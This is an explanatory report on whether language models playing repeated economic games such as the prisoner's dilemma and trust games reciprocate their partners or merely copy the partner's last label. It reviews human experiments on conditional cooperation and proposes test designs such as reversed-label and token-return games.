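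The same results also rule out the simplest kind of reciprocity, in which a player gives back what it last received, because that rule requires the same moves as copying. A departure from copying is not always evidence of kindness. Claude was more generous than strict repayment requires when it cooperated after mutual defection, while GPT-4o was less generous when it defected against a partner who had just cooperated.

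Copying could still be one influence among several. When the model's own last move was L, changing its partner's move from L to R reduced L answers from 50 to 0 in four of the models, and from 50 to 13 in Llama. A copier would change its answers this way, but so would a reciprocator or a strategic cooperator protecting itself from further losses.

The counts may also hide an influence of this kind, because four of the models ran at a temperature of 0 and so gave only their most probable letter. Suppose a model that has just defected gives L a probability of 0.45 if its partner played L, and 0.05 if its partner played R. The partner's letter greatly changes the probability of L, but the model would answer R practically every time in both cases, so the count for L would be 0 out of 50 in each.

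Llama has the highest reciprocity contrast of the five models here, but in Affonso's games Llama 3.3 70B was the only model with a negative index. The two studies used different games, temperature settings and history lengths, and they differed in whether the models wrote out their reasoning. A model's score therefore depends as much on the test conditions as on the model.

### One added sentence can change the reaction

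Pal and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the sentence "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" added to the prompt. All five models then answered R every time, whatever had happened in the previous round. The partner's last letter was still in the prompt, so the instruction overrode any tendency to copy it.

Adding the much vaguer sentence "Play like a pro" also had a large effect on Claude Sonnet 4. The number of times it cooperated after exploiting its partner fell from 50 to 5. This reduced its reciprocity contrast from 0.50 to 0.05 and made its behaviour almost identical to win-stay, lose-shift.

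Llama changed in a similar way when the prompt stated that the interaction would end with probability 0.01 after each round. Adding this sentence reduced how often Llama cooperated after exploiting its partner from 49 times out of 50 to zero, and its answers became those of grim trigger. A 1% chance of ending gives a selfish player little reason to change its behaviour, and Llama's answers stayed almost the same when the researchers raised the probability to 0.5. It therefore seems to have reacted to the presence of the sentence rather than to the expected length of the game.

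GPT-5 responded to the expected length of the game. After exploiting its partner, it cooperated 39 times out of 50 when the chance of the game ending was 20%, but only 9 times out of 50 when the chance was 50%. A strategic cooperator would adjust in this way because it has less to gain from repairing a relationship that may soon end, whereas a pure copier would not adjust. Claude's answers were the same at every probability.

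Seemingly trivial changes to the prompt's wording can also affect cooperation. After mutual defection, Gemini cooperated 21 times out of 50 when the prompt called that round "the previous round", but only 4 times when the prompt called it the first round and said the second was about to begin.

### When the prompt shows two earlier rounds

A model that only copies its partner's last move should give the same answer whatever happened two rounds ago. To see how the models used that earlier round, Pal and colleagues asked them for a move in 21 situations: the first round, the four possible histories before the second round, and the 16 possible combinations of two earlier rounds.

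Four of the models always cooperated after a round in which both players had cooperated. But Claude Sonnet 4 defected if its partner had exploited it in the round before that, even though the partner's last move was L (cooperate). Claude was therefore using more of the record than that last move.

GPT-5 sometimes cooperated immediately after being exploited, provided it had exploited its partner one round earlier. Copying the partner's last move would have meant defecting. A player would cooperate here if it accepted the partner's defection as fair retaliation, or if it was trying to stop the two sides from taking turns defecting.

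### What happens when the game is about to end?

Pal and colleagues then had the models play real games of ten rounds, in all 15 pairings of the five models, including each model with itself. When told that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When told that it would last exactly ten, four still did so, but GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in every game it played.

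GPT-5's defection in the final round fits strategic cooperation. Its partner had cooperated nine times by then, so a model that was either reciprocating or copying its partner's last move would have cooperated again.

The other four models are harder to interpret because nobody defected before the final round, so their games contain no reactions to defection. These models may have been repaying their partners, copying them, repeating their own moves or cooperating unconditionally.

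Other models also defected at the end of a game, as GPT-5 did. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of the ninth rounds and in none of the tenth. GPT-4.1 fell from 47.1% to 1.5%. Both models had played against a program that always cooperates, so they had a partner whose cooperation they could have repaid or copied.

Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate hardly changed, from 55.6% in ninth rounds to 56.9% in tenth rounds. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just not apply backward induction. A model that copied its partner's last move would also keep doing so in the final round, because copying doesn't depend on how many rounds remain.

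## How much of people's conditional cooperation turned out to be reciprocity?

Economists faced the same ambiguity in people's behavior before anyone gave these games to language models. People tend to give more when others give more, and economists usually attributed this to reciprocity. But when researchers removed the possible motives one at a time, much of the effect remained even when people had nothing to reciprocate.

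### The public goods game

In a linear public goods game, each member of a group divides some tokens between a private account and a shared project. The standard version has four players with 20 tokens each. A token in the private account is worth 1 point to its owner. A token in the project is worth 0.4 points to every member, whoever contributed it. If player i contributes gᵢ tokens:

payoff of player i = 20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (total contributed by all four players)

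A player who contributes a token loses 0.6 points and gives each of the other three players 0.4 points. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player therefore contributes nothing, although all four would earn more if they all contributed.

*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001) introduced the usual way to measure how people respond to one another in this game. Each player fills in a table with how much they would contribute for each average contribution the other three might make, from 0 to 20. Half of the subjects were what economists call conditional cooperators, who gave more as the others gave more, and a third were free riders, who gave nothing.

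A player who gives 8 tokens when the others give 8 may be repaying them, conforming to what seems normal, or trying not to end up richer than the others (inequality aversion). The player may also be confused about the payoffs, or may be anchoring, which means letting an irrelevant number influence a decision. Anchoring is the closest human counterpart to a language model that repeats the last label in its prompt.

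### Responding to a group that cannot affect the player

*Conformism and reciprocity in public good provision* (Bardsley and Sausgruber, 2005) looked for conformity by letting subjects see a second group whose contributions had no effect on their earnings. An earlier draft, *Social Interaction Effects in the Laboratory and Society*, describes the design. Each group had six members with 10 tokens each, and every token contributed gave each member of that group half a token. In the most important situations, subjects saw what all six members of the other group and the other five members of their own group had given before choosing their own contribution.

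Each subject faced 13 situations, but only one was a real game that determined their pay. The researchers had made up the contributions in the other 12. They told subjects this in advance without revealing which situation was real, so they could show everyone the same combinations without deceiving anybody. These are the average contributions of the 78 subjects who saw both groups:

| | Outside group gave little | Outside group gave a lot |
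|---|---|---|
| Own group gave little | 2.45 | 2.77 |
| Own group gave a lot | 3.97 | 4.83 |

A pure reciprocator would ignore the outside group, so the two columns would be the same. Instead, generous outsiders raised contributions by 0.32 tokens in one row and 0.86 in the other, an average of 0.59. Generosity in a person's own group raised them by an average of 1.79. The outsiders' effect was about a third as large, which matches the published estimate that conformity accounts for roughly one third of the response. However, the statistical evidence was weak, as the draft's main test gave a p-value of 0.049, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

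The other two thirds can't be assumed to be reciprocity. People may conform more to members of their own group than to outsiders, so the whole response could be conformity, as acknowledged in the draft. The order of events makes this more likely, because the subject's groupmates had supposedly seen the outsiders' contributions before making their own. If they gave a lot after seeing the outsiders give little, the subject might assume they had a good reason and follow them. Conformity therefore probably accounts for more than one third of the response. The design also couldn't separate reciprocity from inequality aversion or confusion.

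### Removing the motives one at a time

Economists in Prague carried out a more complete test in 2018 with 191 students. They used groups of four, with 10 tokens each and a higher return from the project:

payoff of player i = 10 − gᵢ + 0.75 × (total contributed by all four players)

A student who contributed a token lost only 0.25 points, and the other three gained a total of 2.25 points. The researchers chose this high return to encourage conditional cooperation, so they would have more of it to explain.

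The students first chose a contribution without any information about the others. They then filled in four tables, in varying order, stating what they would give for each number from 0 to 10. The game stayed the same, but the number meant something different in each table:

- **Groupmates' choices.** The number was the average that the other three members had chosen to give. Every motive could affect the response.
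- **Outsiders' choices.** The computer set the groupmates' contributions to match those of three people outside the group. The groupmates had not chosen to be kind, but the number still showed how other people behaved.
- **Random contributions.** The computer drew the groupmates' contributions at random. There was no human behaviour to conform to, but the groupmates still paid for these contributions, so a student could still try to even out the earnings.
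- **An unrelated random number.** The computer again drew the groupmates' contributions at random, but the table showed the average of three other random numbers. It held no information about the group.

The researchers then measured the slope of the response, or how many more tokens the students gave on average when the number rose by 1. The drop in slope from one table to the next is the estimated effect of the motive that was removed.

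| Number shown | Slope | Motive removed in the next row | Share of the original slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groupmates' choices | 0.495 | Reciprocity | 0.5% |
| Outsiders' choices | 0.492 | Conformity | About 10% |
| Random contributions | 0.440 | Inequality aversion | About 24% |
| Unrelated random number | 0.322 | None (confusion and anchoring remain) | About 65% |

The estimate for reciprocity was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the evidence for conformity was borderline. The share of students who qualified as conditional cooperators was 58% when the number they saw showed their groupmates' choices, and still 41% when it was random and unrelated to the group.

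The first step removes only intention-based reciprocity, because the student still benefits when the computer sets a high contribution for the groupmates. A student who reciprocates outcomes loses the reason to give more only when the number has nothing to do with the group. The 24% attributed to inequality aversion may therefore include outcome-based reciprocity. Even if the whole 24% were outcome-based reciprocity, reciprocity towards groupmates would account for only about a quarter of the response.

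These shares also depend on the assumption that the effects of the motives add together. Suppose a student wants to repay her groupmates but would also match any number put in front of her. Her answers would stay the same after the researchers removed reciprocity as a motive, so they would attribute her whole response to confusion and anchoring. The method can miss reciprocity in people who have another reason to give the same answer.

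The students might also have overlooked the differences between four similar tables. To check this, the researchers recruited 120 new students and gave each of them only one conditional table. Half responded to their groupmates' choices and half to the random number. The new instructions stated that the random number had no connection with anyone's contribution, and the students took a quiz before filling in the table. The slope was 0.475 for groupmates' choices and 0.282 for the random number, which is 59% as large. Among students who answered every quiz question correctly, the slopes were 0.542 and 0.243, a ratio of 45%. Confusion and anchoring therefore explained less of the response among these students, but still a large part of it. The check did not include the two middle tables, so the near-zero estimate for reciprocity comes only from the original 191 students.

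Cappelletti, Güth and Ploner (2011) had earlier attributed a larger role to reciprocity, using an experiment with a different payoff structure in which each additional token cost more to contribute than the last. They concluded that reciprocity and inequality aversion both mattered among conditional cooperators, while anchoring had only a marginal effect. The Prague researchers took the same results to show that anchoring and inequality aversion had similar effects and reciprocity only a small one. They also thought the game was probably too complex for its subjects, who showed unusually little conditional cooperation.

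### Playing with computers

Houser and Kurzban (2002) removed reciprocity in another way, by replacing the other players with computers, which cannot benefit from a contribution. According to *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion* (2011), their subjects contributed 28.6% of their tokens when grouped with computers and 52.8% when grouped with people.

*The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Ferraro and Vossler, 2010) and *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) both used the contribution table with computer players. In both experiments, about half of the subjects still looked like conditional cooperators. In the 2016 paper, 36 subjects were conditional cooperators and 15 gave nothing, according to the news site ZME Science.

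Confusion can produce this pattern because a player who doesn't know what to do may look to the others for guidance. Ferraro and Vossler found that confused subjects used other players' behaviour as a cue, and that their confusion did not disappear with repetition. In the 2016 experiment, subjects who misunderstood the game tended to cooperate more, and the standard control questions did not guarantee that subjects understood it.

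One objection is that subjects may have been unsure who, if anyone, collected the computers' earnings, and those who suspected a real person did would have had a reason to contribute. The Prague experiment avoided this problem because every player was human and received the earnings, even when the computer chose the contributions.

*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) repeated the comparison with 845 people, who each filled in one table for human groupmates and one for computers. Participants were told that the computer game would affect only their own earnings, and they had to confirm that they were in a group "with the computer only". The share of participants who were conditional cooperators was 76% with humans and 69% with computers. On average, participants contributed 89% as much with computers as with humans.

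Only 7% of the participants cooperated conditionally with humans and gave nothing to computers. This figure leaves out anyone who gave computers a little and humans much more, so it doesn't show that only 7% cared about other people.

People may also, out of habit, treat computers as they treat other people. The 2022 paper argues that this would still leave the usual interpretation of these experiments in doubt. If everyday habits of cooperation carry over to computers, they may also carry over to anonymous strangers in a laboratory, so what people give in either game may not reflect a considered wish to help.

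### How much of the response is confusion?

In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent misunderstanding by making subjects answer a quiz correctly before playing. By the researchers' own measure, only 2.5% of subjects in one experiment and 4% in the other still misunderstood the game. They concluded that social preferences explain giving to people and suggested that social norms may explain giving to computers.

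Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of subjects in the second experiment still failed the comprehension question from 2016, which asked whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a round depends on what the others contribute (it doesn't). A subject might know that the best response to a given contribution is zero, yet still believe that giving more will lead the others to give more in the same round. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that the experiments had no comparison group with fewer control questions, so they can't show that the extra questions reduced confusion. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should minimize confusion instead of using it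 to explain cooperation.

*Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* describes a more direct test, in which experimenters told some participants which strategies would maximize their own income and the group's. This information had no statistically significant effect on their contribution tables or on their behaviour in repeated games. The result is evidence against confusion about the best strategy, but it does not rule out anchoring, since a person can know the best strategy and still be influenced by a number on the page.

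The strongest evidence against blind copying comes from Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*. They studied people who matched the others' average contribution almost exactly, about a quarter of their participants. As well as the standard game, these people played three games in which even a selfish player should contribute something. In one of them, the payoff was:

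1.18(20 − gᵢ) − 0.03(20 − gᵢ)² + 0.4 × (total contributed by all four players)

A player earns the most by contributing 7 tokens, whatever the others do. If the others contribute an average of 3, a player who copies them earns £0.48 less than by contributing 7, and each of the others earns £1.60 less. Copying a low contribution therefore hurts everyone. If the others contribute 12, matching them costs the player money but benefits the group.

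Most of the close matchers copied the others only when it benefited the group. When matching would have hurt everyone, they contributed the amount that earned them the most. They clearly understood the payoffs, and Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that they were following a social norm of cooperation. This is compatible with the results from Prague, which are averages over all the students, including many whose contributions only loosely followed the number shown. It doesn't establish reciprocity, because a person can follow a norm without wanting to repay the others.

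### Running the same test on a language model

The full sequence of tests has been designed for language models but not run on them. Affonso's public goods games, for example, did not include a number described as random.

The test would use four versions of a prompt with the same payoffs and the same number, such as 8. Only the explanation of the number would change:

| What the prompt states about the 8 | Reasons to give more when the number is higher |
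|---|---|
| The other three members chose to give 8 on average | Any of the motives, or copying |
| The software set their contributions to match outsiders' choices | Conformity, outcome-based reciprocity, inequality aversion or copying |
| The software drew their contributions at random | Outcome-based reciprocity, inequality aversion or copying |
| It is a random number unrelated to anyone's contribution | Copying, anchoring or misreading the prompt |

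Researchers would vary the number from 0 to 10 and calculate the slope for each version. If the slopes were 0.80, 0.78, 0.75 and 0.70, the model would be following the number almost regardless of what it meant. If they were 0.80, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.05, most of the response would depend on the other members having chosen their contributions, as intention-based reciprocity predicts.

Some parts of the test would be easier with a model than with people. Each version could go into a separate request, so the model's answer to one could not influence its answer to another. The researchers should also ask about one number at a time, because a table listing every number from 0 to 10 would encourage the model to copy the numbers into the next column.

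Researchers would also need to check that the model understood where the number came from. They could ask it, in a separate request, whether it can learn anything about the other members' contributions from the number. A correct answer would not prove that the model used this information when choosing its own contribution.

The game from Fallucchi and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it changes the payoffs instead of the source of the number. If the others contributed an average of 3 tokens, a model that copied the number would also contribute 3, while one that used the payoffs to help itself or the group would contribute at least 7.

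## Does the model follow the partner's label or what the move does?

The most direct way to tell imitation from reciprocity is to reverse the labels for one player, so that the letter that means "give" for the partner means "keep" for the model.

### The reversed-label test

In the donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the prompt could state these options:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | Give: pays 1 point and the model gets 3 | Keep: nobody gains or loses |
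| Model | Keep: nobody gains or loses | Give: pays 1 point and the partner gets 3 |

A last-move copier and an outcome-based reciprocator always respond differently if each label has opposite effects for the two players. Suppose the partner gives 3 points by playing X and nothing by playing Y, while the model gives 3 points by playing Y and nothing by playing X. If the partner plays X, the copier plays X and gives nothing, while the reciprocator plays Y to give 3 points back. If the partner plays Y, the copier plays Y and gives 3 points to a partner who gave it nothing, while the reciprocator plays X and gives nothing.

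A model may be influenced both by the partner's help and by the partner's letter. Researchers could estimate the two influences by also running the ordinary version, in which X means "give" for both players. Suppose the partner's help raises the model's probability of giving by r, and seeing a letter raises its probability of repeating that letter by k. In the ordinary version, both influences favour returning a gift, so the reciprocity contrast is r + k. In the reversed version they oppose each other, so it is r − k. This gives:

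r = (ordinary contrast + reversed contrast)/2

k = (ordinary contrast − reversed contrast)/2

If the contrasts were 0.80 and 0.20, r would be 0.50 and k would be 0.30. A pure copier would have contrasts of 1 and −1, and a pure reciprocator would have 1 in both versions. The calculation assumes the two influences add together. It also works poorly at a temperature of 0, so it is better to use the probabilities of the two letters when they are available.

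Each prompt should show only one earlier round, and each combination of moves should appear equally often across prompts. In a long reversed game between two cooperators, the partner's column would contain only X and the model's column only Y. A model that just repeated its own past moves would answer Y and appear to reciprocate. This is a risk because Han and colleagues found that models' moves followed their own last move more closely than their partner's last move.

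A literature search found no experiment that gives a language model and its partner opposite labels in a game of this kind. The reversed-label test is so far only a design.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment found for this report, a game called Permuted Levers that studies whether models can coordinate with unfamiliar partners. Two players choose among five levers for ten rounds, and both earn a point whenever they pick the same one. Each player sees the levers through its own random numbering, which stays the same throughout the game. The players know this but don't know either numbering. The numbering is random to stop players from meeting at an obvious choice such as lever 1. However, neither player gives up anything to help the other, so there is no favour to return. Unlike this game, the reversed-label test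 would also tell the model what every label means.

### Other ways to separate the labels

Researchers could also keep the partner's label out of the model's options, or leave labels out of the history altogether.

| Variant | Example | What it removes | What could still look like reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate labels | The partner chooses P or Q, and the model chooses X or Y | The chance to repeat the partner's label | Choosing the option in the same position on the list |
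| New labels every round | Both players choose K or M in one round and T or W in the next | The chance to repeat last round's label, and long runs of one label | Choosing the same position, or repeating the action |
| Moves described in sentences | "The other player paid 1 point so that you got 3" | The partner's label, and the need to look up its meaning | Choosing an option described in similar words |

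With separate labels for each player, a model that gives after P and keeps after Q can't be repeating a letter. But if the prompt lists "give" first for both players, the model could be copying the position of the partner's move in the list. Researchers should therefore shuffle the two lists independently. This variant also can't measure how strongly the model tends to copy the partner's label, because the model can't choose that label.

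Changing the labels every round is more useful in long games, where the history would otherwise repeat the same two letters. But the prompt must then explain what each old label meant, which makes it longer and harder to follow.

Describing the partner's move in sentences makes it easier to understand, but the model can still copy the wording. If the history uses "gave" for the partner's move and one of the model's options is "give points", the model can repeat the word. It would be safer to report only the change in points and use letters for the model's options.

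### Framings that leave the payoffs unchanged

All these variants change how the prompt presents the game but not what the players can earn. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, define this precisely. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two players' actions and uᵢ the payoff of player i. A framing renames the actions using two relabelling maps, φ₁ for player 1 and φ₂ for player 2, and each map gives every action its own name. The framing is payoff-equivalent if, for both players and every pair of actions:

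uᵢ(φ₁(a₁), φ₂(a₂)) in the new framing = uᵢ(a₁, a₂) in the original game

The definition gives each player a separate map, so it covers reversed labels. If the model is player 1, φ₁(give) = Y and φ₂(give) = X. When both players give, the model plays Y, the partner plays X, and each earns 2 points, as in the ordinary version.

*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) uses a broader definition of symmetry that also allows the players to change places. In the ordinary donation game, they can do this and keep their labels. With reversed labels, the game is just as symmetric, but when the players change places, every X must become Y and every Y must become X.

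Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose a benchmark that measures whether a model plays the same way under payoff-equivalent framings. For two framings, the robustness score is:

R = 1 − D/log 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's choices in the two framings. It is 0 if the model chooses each action as often in one framing as in the other, and log 2 if the two sets of choices have no action in common. R therefore runs from 0 to 1, and is 1 when the framing made no difference.

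The benchmark uses cooperation rates estimated from published charts, not new model runs. The charts come from *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024), which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in four one-off games. The benchmark compares two of the stories from those tests, a business meeting between chief executives and a conversation between friends. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated in the business story but cooperated 98.7% of the time in the story about friends, which gives an R of about 0.05.

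Across all models and games, the story about friends raised cooperation by about 44 percentage points. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues then shrank all the effects by 30% to be cautious, which gave an increase of 31 points and an average R of 0.78. GPT-3.5 had the highest score, 0.97, mainly because it rarely cooperated in either story, so a high score doesn't mean that a model plays well.

These results come from old models, and the experiments changed the story rather than the labels. The games also had no earlier round, so the models had no partner's move to copy.

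The score could miss copying in a repeated game. Suppose the partner gives 50% of the time. A copier also gives 50% of the time with either ordinary or reversed labels, so R is 1, even though reversing the labels changes what it does after every move. To detect the copying, researchers would need to calculate R separately for each type of move the partner makes. After a gift, the copier always gives with ordinary labels and never gives with reversed ones, so R is 0.

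### Most relabelling experiments test the meaning of words

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) changed the wording of a prisoner's dilemma one step at a time. Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself and answered with a single word. The original prompt named the game and stated that the Nash equilibrium was for both players to defect. The table shows how often the first player cooperated, averaged over several games at temperature 0.7.

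| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the statement about the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Neutral description of the task | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description and rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square instead of Cooperate and Defect | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

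The three larger models cooperated in all or nearly all rounds when the options were called Cooperate and Defect, but in only 36% to 52% when they were called Circle and Square. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the words sustained the cooperation, and their analysis of the smallest model's internal activity also supported this. The result is less clear for Qwen2.5 72B, which still cooperated in every round of a single Circle and Square game run at a temperature of 0.

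They also generated six new social dilemmas with random payoffs and the labels Circle and Square. The three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time, depending on the model and the game, so their full cooperation didn't carry over to these dilemmas. But the payoffs changed along with the words, so we can't attribute the drop to the words alone.

None of this shows whether a model copies its partner's word. The researchers gave both players the same new labels, so a model that copied "Cooperate" could copy "Circle" just as easily. The word "Cooperate" might have affected only the opening move. If both copies of a model opened with it and then repeated each other's last word, they would cooperate for all 50 rounds. Under Circle and Square, two copiers that opened with different moves would swap moves every round, and each would cooperate half the time. That is close to the average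 for two of the larger models, but checking whether this happened would require the round-by-round records.

The larger models responded to their partners. When any of them played against Llama 3 8B, which usually defected in the original game, both players ended up defecting in nearly every round. The word "Cooperate" therefore did not make the larger models cooperate regardless of what their partner did. They may have been copying the word "Defect", retaliating, or protecting themselves from further losses.

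The same change of wording can also have opposite effects on different models. Hayler and colleagues tested this in a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and must help another player guess which animal it is. The first player can switch a light on or leave it off as a signal, or pay 5 points to let the other player see the animal. When the researchers changed the signals from "on" and "off" to "red" and "blue" but kept the payoffs the same, GPT models paid to reveal the animal more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B did so less often.

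Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. New labels made little difference. They repeated the game with different pairs of letters as labels, with the options in a different order, and with payoffs in points, dollars or coins. Both players cooperated in at most 10% of rounds in all but two of the combinations, both with coins.

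These checks show that GPT-4's refusal to cooperate didn't come from a preference for a particular letter. The refusal is evidence that GPT-4 wasn't copying its partner's last move, because a copier would have cooperated again in the third round. But both players always had the same labels, so the checks can't show whether the partner's letter had a weaker influence.

### Models that prefer a letter or a position

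A reversed-label test can mislead if the model prefers one letter. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, measured this preference in 1,000 repeated games with options A and B. They used each model's internal activity to estimate what it expected its opponent to do, then worked out the best reply. The models often gave the best reply a probability above 0.9 when it was A, but a much lower and widely varying probability when it was B. When the researchers rearranged the labels, the preference followed the letter A, not the first option on the list.

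A model that always answers X would look like a pure copier if the researchers only looked at rounds after the partner played X, and like a pure reciprocator in the reversed version if they only looked at rounds after the partner played Y. They therefore need to show both moves equally often and switch which letter means "give". Two meanings of X for each player, two orders for the model's options, two possible last moves by the partner and two by the model make 32 different prompts. Sending each prompt 50 times would take 1,600 requests.

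The order in which the options are listed may also affect a model's choice. In another game that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used, two players each chose opera or football and earned points only if their choices matched. When the models answered without reasoning first, most pairs settled on opera. Opera was both the first player's favourite and the first option listed, so the researchers couldn't tell which caused the result.

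Software errors can have the same effect as a preference for one letter. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found that a limit on answer length had made some models return empty answers, which their program silently replaced with fixed moves. Replacing every empty answer with X would add false evidence of copying whenever the partner had played X. Researchers should count empty answers separately and keep the original text of every reply.

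### A model may lose track of the labels

A model that reciprocates, in the sense that its answer depends on the help it received, can still fail the reversed-label test. If it wrongly treats X as "give" for both players, it will make exactly the same moves as a copier.

Sobotka and colleagues' results suggest that such mistakes are plausible. They tested whether models could tell which of two types of opponent they were facing. The larger models were more than 75% accurate when each type had a single pattern of play, but less than 65% accurate when each type had one pattern for "blue" rounds and another for "red" rounds. Guessing would give 50%. In the reversed-label test, the meaning of a letter also depends on context, in this case on who played it. However, the prompt states that meaning outright, so the task should be easier than inferring an opponent's type from its past moves.

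Researchers could ask the model, in a separate request, what each letter does for each player. They could also compare its answers when the labels are reversed with its answers when the partner has separate labels, P and Q, since it must look up the meanings in both cases. A model that returns gifts with separate labels but repeats the partner's letter with reversed ones can evidently use a list of meanings. Its failure would then more likely come from a tendency to copy the partner's letter, although reversed meanings are also easier to mix up than separate ones.

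A model that passes the test may still be imitating its partner, by repeating the partner's action instead of the letter. Reversing or replacing labels can't reveal this, because a model that reciprocates a gift and one that copies the action would both give. Telling them apart requires a game in which repeating the partner's action no longer helps the partner.

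## Does the response follow the benefit when roles and payoffs differ?

A model can't copy its partner's action if that action isn't available to it. Suppose an investor sends money to a banker, who then decides how much to pay back. The banker has no option to invest, so a banker that pays more to generous investors can't be repeating their action. It may still be repeating the number the investor sent, so the units used in these games matter.

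### Three games in which one player moves first

In the trust game, the first player (the trustor) decides whether to trust the second (the trustee) with something valuable, and the trustee decides whether to honour that trust. Aspé-Sánchez, Mengotti and colleagues (2020), in *Late Frontal Negativity Discriminates Outcomes and Intentions in Trust-Repayment Behavior*, distinguish two versions. In one, each player has two options. In the other, which they call the investment game, the trustor chooses how much money to send, the experimenter usually triples it, and the trustee chooses how much to send back. Many researchers call both versions the trust game. A selfish trustee who will never meet the trustor again returns nothing.

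In the gift-exchange game, an employer offers a wage and a worker then chooses how much effort to put in. Effort costs the worker something and earns the employer more. The worker cannot repeat a wage of 60 on an effort scale from 1 to 10, but seeing a large number could still draw the worker towards a high number on the scale. Researchers could check for this by numbering the scale backwards, so that 1 means the most effort.

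The sequential prisoner's dilemma has the usual two actions and payoffs, but the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. When the game is played only once, a second player who answers cooperation with cooperation gives up points and can't recover them in a later round, so cooperating can't be strategic. It could still be copying, because both players have the same two actions. The trust and gift-exchange games separate reciprocity from copying an action.

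Biologists have used different goods in the same way. Schweinfurth and Taborsky had Norway rats interact with partners that either did or did not provide one service, such as food, and then let the rats return a different one, such as grooming. The rats groomed a partner more if it had fed them, and fed a partner more if it had groomed them, so they were not repeating what the partner did.

### A trust game with tokens

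A trust game prompt gives a language model several numbers, and the model could answer by repeating any of them. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) puts a model in the role of a banker, tells it that an investor's $50 has grown to $150, and asks how much of the $150 it would return. If the model answers $50 or $150, it may be choosing to return the original investment or the full amount, or it may be repeating a number from the prompt.

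Having the model return the benefit in a different unit separates reciprocity from imitation. Suppose the model and its partner each start with 10 points. The partner sends 4, which arrive as 12, so the partner now has 6 points and the model has 22. The model can send back tokens, each of which moves half a point from the model to the partner.

| What the model does | Points returned | Tokens returned |
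|---|---|---|
| Copies the number sent | 2 | 4 |
| Repays what the gift cost the partner | 4 | 8 |
| Copies the number that arrived | 6 | 12 |
| Equalises the two players' earnings | 8 | 16 |
| Matches the benefit it received | 12 | 24 |

To equalise earnings, the model must close a gap of 16 points. Each point it returns narrows the gap by 2, so it must return 8 points, or 16 tokens, and both players finish with 14 points.

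If the model gave points instead of tokens, copying the number sent and repaying the cost would both give 4, while copying the number that arrived and matching the benefit would both give 12. With tokens, the two strategies in each pair give different answers because a copier repeats the number without converting it.

One overlap remains between returning half of the 12 points received and copying the number of tokens that arrived, because 6 points is 12 tokens. Researchers can separate the two by making each token worth a quarter of a point. The two copiers would still return 4 and 12 tokens, but every rule based on value would return twice as many tokens as before, so the even split would return 24.

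Changing the starting amounts separates the wish to equalise earnings, one of the motives in the public goods experiments, from the other rules in the table. If the model starts with nothing, it has 12 points after the transfer and its partner has 6. Equalising then takes 6 tokens (3 points) instead of 16 tokens. The other rules still give the same answers because the gift and its cost are unchanged.

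The amount the partner sends should also vary, and should sometimes be zero. If the partner sends nothing, every rule in the table returns nothing, so any tokens the model gives are unconditional generosity. Researchers could measure that generosity more directly by giving the model 22 points and the partner 6, with no earlier transfer, and asking the model how much to give. This is close to the dictator game in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), in which models divide $100.

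The token test is so far only a design.

### Returning more because one has more

Researchers usually report returns in the trust game as a share of the money available to the trustee. A trustee who always gives away 30% of what it has will return more points after a larger transfer only because it has more to give, so the raw amount could be mistaken for greater generosity.

People return a larger share to those who trusted them with more. Aspé-Sánchez and colleagues had 20 students play as trustees in 60 rounds each. Their supposed partners had €12 and could send any part of it, and the experimenters tripled whatever was sent. In half of the rounds, the students believed that the partner had chosen the amount. In those rounds, by the fitted results, they returned about 14% of the money when the partner had sent a third of the €12 and about 32% when the partner had sent all of it. In the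 other rounds, the students knew that a computer had set the amount, and they returned 18% and 22%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The students had just as much money in both kinds of round, so wealth alone can't explain why they returned a much larger share of large investments when they believed the partner had chosen the amount. With only 20 students, the exact percentages are uncertain.

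### What language models return

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, measured how models' returns changed with the amount sent. They tested the web versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024, and those models have long been replaced. Both players started with 12 points. The sender could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and the receiver got three times that amount and could return any number of its points.

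In this game, the rules from the token example would produce the following returns, given as percentages of all the points the receiver holds.

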